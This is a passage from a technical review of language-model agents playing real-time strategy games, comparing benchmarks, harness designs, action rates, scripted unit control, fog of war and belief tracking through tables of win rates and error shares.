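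*Beyond Scaling* compares four text models with versions that also process images. It reports how many actions each model took per game, what share of its tool calls failed, and what share of those failures were spatial errors, such as misjudging a distance. The last column gives the share of all tool calls that failed because of a spatial error, which is the product of those two shares.

| Model | Actions per game | Calls that failed | Spatial share of failures | Spatial failures per 100 calls |
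|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 178 | 32.0% | 29.5% | 9.4 |
| GLM-4.6V (vision) | 72 | 13.8% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 492 | 30.9% | 33.6% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct (vision) | 200 | 50.5% | 8.2% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 43 | 30.2% | 18.9% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking, vision) | 33 | 54.5% | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 95 | 18.9% | 32.1% | 6.1 |
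| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking (vision) | 53 | 60.4% | 20.0% | 12.1 |

The vision models took between 23% and 60% fewer actions, which *Beyond Scaling* attributes to the time needed to process images. Spatial errors made up a smaller share of their failures in all four pairs. As a share of all calls, they fell in three pairs but doubled in the fourth, the pair of 30-billion-parameter thinking models.

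The paper also states that vision generally reduces tool-call errors, but its figures show this only for GLM. All three Qwen vision models failed in more than half of their calls, far more often than the text versions. If the action counts include failed calls, the Instruct model made about 340 valid actions per game without vision and 99 with it. The vision version judged distances better, but slower play and other kinds of error cut its valid actions by more than two thirds.

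Reasoning also made Qwen more accurate and less active. The Thinking version of the 30-billion-parameter text model failed in 19% of its calls, compared with 31% for the Instruct version, but took a fifth as many actions.

In STAR's real-time tournament, extra actions seemed to stop helping at some point. Qwen3-32B, with 43 actions per game, had the lowest rating of the four text models, and the Thinking model, with 95, had the second lowest. GLM-4.6 rated slightly higher than the Instruct model despite taking about a third as many actions. Four models are weak evidence, but the pattern resembles AlphaStar's results, where raising the action limit helped a great deal when it was very low but not when it was high.

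Actions per game is also a less exact measure than actions per minute, because a quick victory leaves time for fewer actions. STAR's action list includes requests for information as well as commands to units, so a model that kept checking the map could have a high action count while giving few commands.

### A fixed budget of orders in Red Alert

Benchmark designers can also make sure that no model gains an advantage by giving more orders. *From Winning to Understanding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this in Red Alert, a strategy game from 1996. Each model can give only a limited number of infrequent, high-level commands about its economy and army. Fixed code turns these commands into orders for individual units and always carries out the same command in the same way.

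Six leading models played 30-minute matches against scripted opponents with different styles and against one another. They also had to follow tactical instructions from people, such as surrounding the enemy or keeping fragile units at the back. No model was best at everything. One might manage its economy well but coordinate its army badly. Another followed instructions precisely but lost to opponents that adapted.

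A budget equalizes the number of decisions models make only if it is low enough for the slowest model to use in full. In Brood War Bench, a cap of 30 APM would have left the averages of all ten leading entries unchanged. A cap of 10 would have slowed all of them except GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort. Only a cap of 8 or lower would have given all ten the same rate. The budget must also be low enough for a model on a slow host, or the host's speed will still affect how many orders the model can give.

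When a budget is that low, a model can't win by giving a huge number of commands, so the comparison depends more on which commands it chooses. The fixed code also keeps poor control of individual units from hiding a good plan. But if the game keeps running while the models think, slower models still act on older information, even though every model gives the same number of commands.

A low limit on actions also removes part of what makes real-time strategy hard. Players normally have to decide whether to attend to a battle or the economy, and whether to act now or think for longer. When a model can give only a few commands at fixed times, it gains little from being fast, and it can't use a single Probe to keep an opponent too busy to build an army. Commands also still differ in value under such a limit. "Attack the enemy base" can set off hundreds of small actions, and how well those go depends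 on the code that carries them out.

*STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Red Alert running while three agents, all using GLM-5.1, make the decisions. A strategic agent sets priorities, a logistics agent handles construction and production, and a tactical agent commands the army. Each agent decides at its own regular interval and has only one request open at a time, so a slow strategic decision doesn't hold up production. The logistics and tactical agents can also start a new decision when the strategic agent sends a new instruction. These instructions give them the shared plan that Codex's subagents lacked.

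The system won 3 of 10 matches at first, and 10 of 10 after Tian and colleagues gave the strategic agent advice drawn from earlier games. The decision intervals stayed the same, so the gain didn't require more frequent decisions. The comparison covered one map and one scripted opponent.

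## Who controls the units between model calls

A language model that takes 19 seconds to answer leaves its soldiers without new orders for 19 seconds at a time. If they meet the enemy in that gap, something other than the model has to choose their targets and decide whether they retreat. It may be the game engine, which in most strategy games makes idle units fire at enemies within range. It may also be a script in the harness, conditional orders the model wrote earlier, or a second, faster model. A win is therefore partly the result of whatever controlled the units between calls.

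### Scripts that do the fighting

Scripts do the most in TextStarCraft II, a text interface to StarCraft II that Ma, Mi and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (NeurIPS 2024). The model chooses macro actions from a list, such as "build Cybernetics Core", "scout with 1 probe" or "attack enemy base". Python scripts then choose where buildings go and which enemies the soldiers target.

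Five minutes into one match, the model learned that its Zerg opponent had a Roach Warren, the building that lets Zerg players produce Roaches. It inferred that an early attack was likely and ordered two defensive structures, a Photon Cannon and a Shield Battery. Researchers want to test this kind of decision, and the model made it without having to choose where to place either building.

The Chain of Summarization method lets the model keep up with the game. The harness shortens each of the last K observations, usually with fixed rules, and combines them into a summary of the period. The model then uses this summary to describe the situation, infer the opponent's likely strategy, make recommendations and, finally, make K decisions. The harness queues these decisions and carries out one per game step, so the units still have orders while observations accumulate for the next summary.

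Ma and colleagues tested nine models in 20 games each against level 5 of the game's built-in AI. (Papers use different names for the same difficulty levels, so numbers are safer.)

| Model | Wins out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 |
| GLM-4 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 |
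| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 |

Level 6 was much harder, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won only 8% of its games there.

The fine-tuned models had trained on logs of GPT-3.5's games and gave their decisions without written reasoning. They mostly mass-produced one type of soldier, the Stalker, yet Qwen 1.8B won more games than three much larger commercial models. Twenty games are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result suggests that a nearly fixed plan can work well when scripts handle the fighting. The paper's claim that this small model plays about as well as a Gold-league human also depends on those scripts.

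### The same model with less help

The harness in *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) can give the model much finer control. For the Protoss alone it offers more than 100 text actions, many of which need screen coordinates or the code of a particular unit. Several copies of the model divide the work. A Commander directs the army, a Developer manages the economy, a Builder places buildings, and each Combat Group moves its own units. The harness queries them all at once, so adding more doesn't lengthen the wait.

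The harness also has two simplified modes. "Easy control" replaces the Combat Groups with broad commands to the whole army, and "easy build" lets the Developer order a building without saying where it should go. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with different combinations of these modes, playing 12 games at each level:

| Mode | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
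| Easy control, easy build | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% |
| Model controls combat groups | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model places buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest evidence of how much scripted help can matter. When the model took over the fighting, its economy developed as before, but its win rate at level 3 fell from 92% to zero. Having it place buildings was just as damaging, because the Builder often chose dangerous or invalid spots. The harder modes also require more copies of the model to coordinate through messages, so some of the losses may come from poor teamwork rather than poor control of units.

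Results from small battles without any economy suggest that unit control is a real weakness for language models. GPT-4o-mini won half of its battles in one scenario and 20% in another, but none in the remaining four. In one of those four, three Stalkers face three Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots have to get close, so a good player moves the Stalkers back between shots. GPT-4o-mini killed enemies worth only 9% as much as the units it lost. Li and colleagues also saw models invent facts about the game and sometimes damage their own side.

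*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* gives the model detailed control as well, in full games with all three factions, but reports far better results. The model writes its actions in JSON, with codes for individual units and target locations. A Planner writes a command such as "Build a Barracks", an Executor translates it into JSON, and a Verifier checks the work of each and sends back corrections. These win rates are against level 6, averaged over 60 games:

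| Model | Win rate | Valid actions | Average length of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 48% | 13.5 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 45% | 73% | 8 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 89% | 6.4 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on its own best play | 72% | 86% | 6.8 minutes |

The fine-tuned model also won 73% of its games at level 7, where GPT-4o-mini had won none even with both easy modes.

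Detailed control therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's play. But these models had a different kind of help. A Verifier checks the Planner's commands against rules written by experts, and the harness lists units next to their neighbours so that the model can tell which buildings are attached to each other. The two papers used different models, maps and opposing factions, so comparing them can't show which kind of help made the difference.

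### Fifty tools and no battle

*OpenRA-RL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets language models play Red Alert through 50 tool calls. The game continues when no command is waiting, so a slow model doesn't delay it. The harness stores up to 16 commands for the engine but only the newest observation, so the model never has to work through a backlog of old ones.

In a demonstration, Qwen3 32B played five games against the easiest built-in opponent. It scored between 0.58 and 0.80 for its economy but zero for combat, because neither side lost a unit. All five games ended in draws when time ran out.

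Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to turn an economy into an attack, but the games may have been too short to tell. The engine normally runs at about 25 ticks a second. The longest game lasted 30 minutes of real time but recorded only 1,621 ticks, or about 65 seconds of play at normal speed. The three shortest recorded between 509 and 621 ticks, or about 20 to 25 seconds.

One log may explain the zero for combat. The model used 57% of its calls on a tool called "advance", which skips ahead in the game. In the log, calls to skip 100, 60, 130 and 80 ticks each moved the tick counter by only 51. The model may have spent most of each game thinking while the game barely moved. If so, the zero is very weak evidence that it couldn't fight.

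### Orders with conditions attached

In RTSGameBench, Kim and colleagues have the model plan ahead so that it still controls the units between calls. Their agent, RTSGameAgent, divides its soldiers into groups and gives each group one of three commands. The "move" command sends a group to a target and has it stop to fight any enemies it meets. The "move_force" command sends it there without fighting, and "stop" makes it hold its position. A larger army doesn't need more commands unless the model creates more groups.

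Because a full match allows only one scheduled call per minute of game time, the model writes a small flow chart of commands for each group of units. A group might advance to a meeting point and continue to the enemy base once it has finished moving, but return home if its average health falls below 40%. The four possible conditions for switching commands are that the group has nothing left to do, its health is low, it has lost too many units, or a set time has passed. The model sets the thresholds, and fixed code checks the conditions and switches the group to its next command.

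The code carries out these switches, but the model chose them, so it deserves more credit for them than for a script's decisions. Each condition depends only on the group's own state, so the model can't order one group to attack when another arrives. It can only guess how long the other group will take and set a timer.

Kim and colleagues therefore added three alarms that pause the game and call the model early:

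- The number of visible enemies has grown by at least half, and by at least five units, since the last call.
- The player has lost at least 30% of its combat units, and at least five, since the last call.
- The commander, the player's most important unit, is below half health.

Here the harness decides what counts as an emergency, and the model decides what to do about it.

RTSGameAgent also has two kinds of memory. A short-term log records events between calls, such as enemy sightings, losses and shortages. Before each decision, the model merges this log into a long-term summary of the match and picks out what matters now. The harness then clears the log.

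### Models and people in Beyond All Reason

RTSGameBench has four types of full match. The model or person takes one place, and the built-in AI takes all the others, including any allies. Gemini-3.7-Flash was best or tied for best among eight models in every setting. The table shows its win rates over 30 games beside those of people, who used the same interface and played 10 games per setting. Each cell gives the results against the easy, normal and hard AI.

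| Match | Gemini-3.7-Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100%, 43%, 30% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Two against two | 83%, 40%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Three against four | 17%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20%, 7%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 70% |

The game pauses while the model thinks, and people won using the same interface, so neither slow answers nor the interface can explain these gaps. The model seems to have particular trouble when it is outnumbered or faces several enemies. In those matches, its average army strength fell well below the other players'.

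Kim and colleagues also designed five mini-games to find out where the models struggle. Five experienced players tried them without knowing what each was meant to test, and all five gave the intended skill the highest rating, or tied for highest, in every game. Another part of the benchmark uses language models to create new mini-games from a user's description. The results below are for the middle difficulty:

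| Mini-game | Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Reach income and unit targets within 10 minutes | 83% (Grok-4.6) | 100% |
| Base assault | Scout a fortified base and destroy a building inside it | 57% (Grok-4.6) | 100% |
| Defence on several fronts | Protect five buildings from staggered attacks | 60% (Gemini-3.7-Flash, Muse-Spark-1.2) | 100% |
| Team battle | Fight beside an ally the player doesn't control | 40% (Gemini-3.7-Flash) | 80% |
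| Waves | Prepare for attackers whose types the player knows in advance | 43% (Gemini-3.7-Flash) | 80% |

Grok beat Gemini at production, 83% to 67%, but won only 13% of its multi-front defences. Evidently, a model can build an army well but use it badly. Harnesses that leave the fighting to scripts would hide this difference.

### How much the harness changes the score

Kim and colleagues also rebuilt three older StarCraft II harnesses for Beyond All Reason and ran them with the same models. One of these, SwarmBrain, combines a model for strategy and a model for commands with simple reflexes, such as pulling damaged units away from enemies. These are the win rates in one-against-one matches against the easy AI:

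| Harness | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Summarization | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 7% | 13% |
| SwarmBrain | 80% | 53% | 10% |
| RTSGameAgent | 100% | 67% | 57% |

Changing the harness raised Gemini's win rate from 17% to 100%. With the RTSGameAgent harness, replacing GPT-5.6-Luna with another model raised the win rate from 20% to 100%. The choice of harness therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model. SwarmBrain worked much better with GLM than with GPT-5.6-Terra, so the ranking of two models can depend on the harness.

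The older harnesses might have done better with more adaptation to the new game, and RTSGameAgent's developers had an incentive to tune their own. But the low score for Chain of Summarization also shows that a script can limit how well a model plays. In this version, a script sends the whole army to attack after 20 minutes and repeats the order every five minutes, so the model can't attack at minute eight even if there is a perfect opportunity.

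To find out which parts of RTSGameAgent helped, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time and played 30 games against the normal AI:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 43% |
| Without early calls | 33% |
| Without memory | 20% |
| Without images | 20% |
| Without conditional follow-ups | 13% |
| Without group control, follow-ups or early calls | 7% |

The difference of three games between the top two rows could easily be chance, but the loss from removing the follow-ups is probably real. Without them, the army's share of the two sides' combined strength fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40, but its share of the destruction fell further, from 0.49 to 0.37. The model had nearly as many soldiers, but they fought less effectively between calls.

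### A fast model beside a slow one

A second language model can also act while the first is still reasoning. In AgileThinker, an agent built by Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 is the slow planner and DeepSeek V3 is the fast responder. R1 starts from a snapshot of the game and keeps reasoning while the game moves on. Near the end of each game step, V3 receives the latest game state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action.

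In one game of Snake, V3 alone went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. R1 alone identified the trap but was still processing an old position when a move was due. In AgileThinker, V3 used R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap and steered towards safer food.

The advantage grew as the games became harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, V3's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In the real-time test, with six minutes per step, the scores were:

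| Game | AgileThinker | V3 alone | R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

V3 needs enough time to use what R1 has written. It did poorly with 500 tokens and best with about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked, and 5,000 in Freeway. AgileThinker also uses more computation than either model alone, which may explain some of its advantage.

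In a strategy game, a model in R1's role might plan the economy while one in V3's role commands the army. A win would then be entirely the work of language models, though not of one model alone. Wen and colleagues haven't tested this, and their fast model would still be much too slow for a StarCraft battle. The method also requires access to the slow model's unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide.

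### Do scripts reveal strategy or replace it?

Supporters of scripted help argue that when a model loses because it can't pull back a wounded Stalker in time, the loss shows nothing about its strategy. Kim and colleagues say that the automation in Beyond All Reason affects how units carry out commands, not which commands the player gives. The Red Alert benchmark with a fixed command budget is based on similar reasoning. In Beyond All Reason, the opponent's units get the same automatic targeting and route-finding, so this help doesn't favour the model.

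Li and colleagues object that simplified interfaces remove much of what makes StarCraft difficult. In their own tests, GPT-4o-mini looked competent at level 3 only while it had the simplified controls, which suggests that scripts could win games for a weak planner without this being visible in the win rate. TextCraft largely avoids this problem by having models order units directly, but its game is far simpler.

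Scripts can't make up for every bad plan. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with the same scripts and two different prompts. At level 4, it won 12.5% of games with a simple prompt and 84% with a longer one that guided it through its own situation, the enemy's strategy and its next decisions. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) found a similar effect in TextStarCraft II. With expert tactics and a list of priorities in its prompt, the model built a fleet of Carriers, powerful late-game ships, and won. Without the tactics, it never worked out that it needed Carriers, and without the priorities, it lacked the resources to build them. It lost in both cases, but each version played only three games.

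These experiments show that the plan matters, but a good plan written before the match might have worked just as well as one the model made during it.

### Running the scripts without the model

A direct test would keep the scripts, maps and opponents the same and replace the model with much simpler planners:

| Planner | Where its orders come from |
|---|---|
| Idle | It gives no orders |
| Random | It picks legal orders at random, as often as the model gives them |
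| Fixed | It follows one written plan, whatever the opponent does |
| Replay | It repeats the model's orders from a different match at the same times |
| Model | It responds to the current match |

Suppose the model wins 60% of its games. If the random planner wins 50%, the scripts account for most of the model's success. If the random planner wins 5% and the fixed planner wins 58%, the scripts need a sensible plan, but the model's thinking during the match adds almost nothing. If the fixed planner wins only 20%, the model probably adds something valuable. The replay planner would show how much of that value comes from responding to the opponent, because it gives the same kinds of orders as the model without looking at the game.

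*STEMGym* (2026) ran a test like this outside games, on an agent that operates an electron microscope with a limited dose of electrons. On a defect-finding task, the agent scored 0.292 with a language model as its planner, 0.304 with fixed rules and 0.283 with no planner. Scores varied too much between runs for these differences to be meaningful. Someone who saw only the first score might have credited the language model with work that the rest of the system did.

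No study of language models in real-time strategy games seems to have run the full set. The closest is an experiment in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026). Its agent, EpicStar, plays through a modified TextStarCraft II interface and has a memory of five games won by a rule-based program. At each moment, EpicStar finds the most similar situation at the same point in those games and copies what the program did. Every so often, a language model also proposes actions, which EpicStar uses when it finds no action in its memory.

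Wu and Hu also tested EpicStar without the model's proposals. Their published procedure calls the language model only to make those proposals, so this version appears to play without one. Each version played 40 games per level, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model in the complete version:

| Version | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EpicStar | 67.5% | 30% |
| Copied actions only | 60% | 17.5% |

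The language model added three wins at level 5 and five at level 6, but either difference could be due to chance. The copied actions also matched the 60% win rate that GPT-4 Turbo achieved at level 5 with Chain of Summarization, though on different maps.

The experiment shows that a win rate of about 60% against level 5 is possible without a language model planning during the match. It can't show how often the scripts would win with a bad plan, because copying is a much stronger way to plan than choosing at random. Copying draws on winning games and takes the current situation into account.

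## Fog of war and what the model is told

A player who loses sight of an enemy army can still infer roughly how far it could have moved since it was last seen, and that it was probably on its way to attack something. How well a language model can make these inferences depends on the harness as well as the fog. The harness may pass on only what is in view now, add a record of earlier sightings, or reveal things that the fog should hide.

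### Private observations and beliefs

*Beyond Scaling* defines its wargame, STAR, as a partially observable, zero-sum stochastic game. For two players, the core of the definition is:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ¹, aₜ²)

oₜ¹ = O¹(sₜ) and oₜ² = O²(sₜ)

The state sₜ contains every unit on both sides. Each player chooses an action, and the transition rule T gives the probability of each possible next state. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Neither player receives sₜ. Each gets a private observation, written oₜ¹ for player 1, which covers only what that player's own units can see.

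In chess, both players see the whole board, so they rarely need to remember how the pieces got there. Under fog of war, an observation from a minute ago may contain the only evidence about an army that is now out of sight. A player's belief is the probability of each possible state given everything the player has seen and done so far:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A scout that finds nothing can change this belief a great deal. Suppose a quarter of opponents attack early and the rest build a second base. A scout checks the usual place for that base and finds it empty. Early attackers never build there, and a third of the others haven't started yet. The probability of an early attack is now

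0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.5

so it has doubled, although the scout didn't see a single enemy. (The numbers are invented.)

A player's beliefs about the enemy also have to change when no new information comes in, because the enemy keeps moving. How they should change depends on what the enemy is likely to do, which the player can only guess. A language model has to work out what is likely from the text in its context, not from a stored table of probabilities, so it can't use an old sighting that the text leaves out.

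### How harnesses show the unknown

In TextCraft, Artiles and colleagues mark unexplored ground with question marks and label old sightings with the tick they date from, but the model still has to judge how far to trust an old sighting. Workers move two squares per tick, so the one that Haiku had last seen 20 ticks earlier could have moved 40 squares and been almost anywhere on the map, which is 32 squares wide.

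STAR gives the type and position of each known enemy unit but only a rough idea of its size. In a sample observation, the player's cavalry has 95 of its 100 soldiers, while the count for an enemy archer unit is given only as "high". A unit's attack weakens as it loses soldiers, so without an exact enemy count the model can't calculate exactly how a fight will go. Models also have to request this information through tool calls, which takes time when the game is running.

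In RTSGameBench, Kim and colleagues give the model a map of the whole battlefield and up to four close-up views. With fog on, both the images and the text cover only what the player's side can see. The harness picks the close-ups by a fixed order of priority, starting with recent fighting and a badly damaged commander, so the model doesn't have to decide where to look, whereas a human player or AlphaStar with its camera does.

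Two other harnesses give the model less information about the past. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a turn-based game in which two models try to destroy each other's base under fog of war. Its harness records enemy buildings but not enemy units. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, convert each observation into text that includes only the enemies in view.

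| Test | Enemies in view | Enemies seen earlier |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Exact position and health | Last position, with the tick |
| RTSGameBench | Exact position and health, plus images | A log of sightings, which the model summarises |
| *Age of LLM* | Exact position | Buildings with the turn of the last sighting; units disappear |
| Zhang and colleagues' standard format | Type, position and health | Nothing |

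### Memory and leaks

When a harness stores enemy sightings, the model has less to remember. Someone playing StarCraft has to remember that six tanks were heading north half a minute ago, while a model in TextCraft can read the equivalent in its prompt. Two models with the same score in different harnesses may therefore differ a lot in how well they keep track of an enemy.

When Kim and colleagues removed their agent's memory, its win rate fell from 43% to 20%, which gives some idea of how much this help matters. The agent still saw almost as much of the map, as its share of the players' total vision fell only from 0.33 to 0.30 (an even share would be 0.5). But its share of the destruction fell from 0.49 to 0.34, so it seems to have gathered nearly as much information and used it less well. The memory also covers battles and shortages, however, so the drop doesn't reflect lost sightings alone.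 With 30 games per version, a gap in wins this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Artiles and colleagues let models keep private notes between ticks. Over 180 games, models with notes won 61 and lost 114 against copies of themselves without notes. The TextCraft harness already lists earlier enemy sightings, so the notes may have added little except more text to write and read. The result might differ in a harness that shows only the enemies in view.

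Leaking hidden information to the model is more serious, because it removes the fog of war. The game engine stores the position of every unit, and a carelessly written harness could give the model the full list. The model would then have no reason to scout and no opponent could surprise it, so its win rate would not measure how well it copes with hidden information.

Leaks can also be small. One STAR command takes a faction's name and returns its number of units and a list of the survivors. The documentation requires only that the name be valid, and the sample prompt recommends querying the enemy's state as well as one's own. The documentation doesn't specify whether the engine filters the reply for fog of war. If the engine doesn't, a model can find out how many enemies are left without scouting.

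Developers can check for leaks by moving an enemy unit from one hidden place to another and comparing the text before and after. If the player's units see the same things in both cases, the text should be identical. Error messages should be identical too, since a message like "path blocked by enemy tank" reveals a tank that the player may never have seen.

### When fog and delay combine

Suppose an enemy unit moves 3 cells a second, and the player last saw it 20 seconds before the harness sent its observation. The unit could be anywhere within 60 cells of that spot. The model then takes 19 seconds to answer, about as long as GPT-6.1-sol took in arcade games. When the order takes effect, the sighting is 39 seconds old and the unit could be up to 117 cells away. The area it could be in has grown from about 11,300 cells to 43,000, almost fourfold.

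In general, if the unit moves at speed v, the sighting is τ seconds old and the action age is A, the radius is

r = v(τ + A)

and the delay multiplies the area by ((τ + A)/τ)². The table shows this for sightings of different ages:

| Age of the sighting in the observation | Radius at the observation | Radius when the order takes effect | Area multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 cells | 60 cells | 400 |
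| 20 seconds | 60 cells | 117 cells | 3.8 |
| 60 seconds | 180 cells | 237 cells | 1.7 |

Delay thus does proportionally more damage to fresher information, and it limits what scouting can achieve. Even if a scout were watching the enemy at the moment of the observation, the radius would be 57 cells when the order took effect. An instant answer based on the 20-second-old sighting would give a radius of 60 cells, so a slow model with excellent scouts can be about as uncertain as a fast model with mediocre ones.

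The circle is a worst case, because cliffs and map edges rule out much of it and an army is usually heading for a particular place. A player who infers that the enemy is heading for the second base can defend that base and ignore most of the 43,000 cells. Such inference matters more as the delay grows, since the model has to predict where the enemy will be when its order arrives.

### TextCraft's reading quiz

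It makes sense to check that a model can read what the harness shows before blaming its guesses about hidden units. Artiles and colleagues took 40 observations from recorded games, spread over five maps and all stages of play, and wrote five questions about each. Of the 200 questions, 106 were about facts stated in the text, such as how many soldiers the player had. The other 94 needed one step of reasoning, such as working out which units could hit a particular enemy without moving. The nine models saw the rules and one observation at a time.

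| Model | Facts (of 106) | Reasoning (of 94) | Wins in 100 tournament games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 106 | 94 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 105 | 93 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 106 | 94 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 94 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 | 94 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 103 | 89 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 101 | 91 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 88 | 4 |

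Every model scored between 96% and 100%, so misreading the text is unlikely to explain the gaps in win rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a perfect score but won fewer than half its games.

But the quiz can't show how well models reason about hidden units, because Artiles and colleagues kept a question only if a checking program could answer it from the text alone. That rule is sensible for a reading test, but it excludes questions such as where the enemy's army has probably gone.

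The quiz also made reading easier than it is in a match, because each question pointed the model to the fact that mattered. A player has to notice that fact unprompted among dozens of others. The models took the quiz with high reasoning effort, but in the tournament Haiku played with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.1 Pro played at a low setting. Haiku got every factual question right, but in team games it told its ally 25 times that its barracks was ready, and 21 of those claims were false. Fog did not cause these errors, because the barracks was Haiku's own building.

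### Illegal orders as a measure of belief

Ricci tried to measure what models believe during play by looking at their illegal actions. Fifteen models played 54 matches on a grid of 13 by 7 squares, with up to three actions per turn. The engine rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions as illegal. Of these, 101 targeted a square the player couldn't see, 55 named a unit that didn't exist or belonged to someone else, and 14 attacked a square with no valid target. These three errors make up 58% of the illegal actions, and Ricci concludes that the rate of illegal actions largely measures how well models keep track of a hidden, changing board.

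The models in *Age of LLM* start afresh each turn, with the current board, the results of their last turn and the diplomatic messages so far. They aren't given the earlier positions of enemy units, so they can hardly track them. Most of these errors look more like a failure to check an order against the current observation than a failure to track enemy units. They make up about 3% of all actions, which fits the few percent of wrong answers on TextCraft's quiz.

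Counting illegal actions also misses the most damaging false beliefs. A model that wrongly thinks a base is undefended and sends all its tanks there has given legal orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, 1.1%, and won two of its five matches, while GPT-5.5 had 5.6% and won all seven. In TextCraft, the top three models gave 19,925 attack orders, none of them against a target outside their vision. They evidently knew which enemies were in view, but this doesn't show that they guessed well about enemies they couldn't see.

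### Predicting the enemy in StarCraft II

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction directly by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 50,000 examples of StarCraft II play. The trained model serves as a world model, which takes the current observation and the player's planned actions and writes out a prediction of the observation five seconds later.

They scored its predictions by matching predicted units with real ones and measuring the distance between them, with a penalty for units that the prediction missed or invented. Lower scores are better. For comparison, they also scored a "prediction" that simply copied the current observation:

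| | World model | Copy of the current observation |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own units and buildings | 3.46 | 8.37 |
| Enemy units and buildings | 18.09 | 16.13 |

The world model predicted the player's own side much better than copying did, but the enemy's side slightly worse. It predicted the health of enemy units better than copying, so it had learned something about fights, but it couldn't work out from a single observation where the enemy would turn up. Zhang and colleagues then trained a version that also saw the two previous observations. Its predictions about the enemy were slightly better but still poor. Zhang and colleagues leave proper modelling of beliefs to future work.

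A single written prediction may also be the wrong way to represent a belief. If an army is equally likely to attack from the left or the right, a belief can give each side 50%, but a predicted observation has to put the army in one place. *StarCraft Defogger*, a 2018 program that Zhang and colleagues mention, came closer to estimating a belief. It inferred the hidden state from all observations so far but didn't account for the player's planned actions.

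Even so, the world model helped Qwen3-32B win more matches. The language model proposed an action, was shown the predicted result, and could then revise the action. Against three levels of the built-in AI, it won 28 of 60 matches with the world model and 13 of 60 without it. Much of the gain probably came from running its own economy better, since it spent far less time unable to train units for lack of supply. The game was also paused during each decision. Decisions by the smaller Qwen3-8B took 11.6 seconds on average, so in real time the moment predicted by the five-second forecast would have passed before the order arrived.

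### Scouting, and fog on or off

A model's share of vision is the most direct measure of scouting in these tests, and *From Winning to Understanding* also logs visibility in Red Alert. In Kim and colleagues' matches, the agent's share fell from 0.33 to 0.20 without images, even though the text still listed every visible enemy. This is probably because the map image also shows which areas are dark, while the text, as Kim and colleagues describe it, has nothing like TextCraft's question marks. However, images have a drawback in real-time play, since vision models gave fewer orders in STAR.

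Scouting also matters in Kim and colleagues' base-assault mini-game. At its hardest level, the best model won 40% of the time and people won 70%. But the player also has to build an army and use it well, so a loss could have causes other than poor scouting. Ricci's data can't show whether models choose to scout on their own, because the prompt advised them to send out a drone early.

No one seems to have published a comparison of the same language-model agent on the same real-time strategy task with fog on and off, so the effect of fog has not been isolated. RTSGameBench has fog in two of its five mini-games, but these are different tasks from the other three. STAR supports several levels of visibility, but its published results use the standard one, with fog on. Partway through the project, Ricci made enemy resource deposits visible to scouts, but also halved the strength of each player's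 base in the same update.

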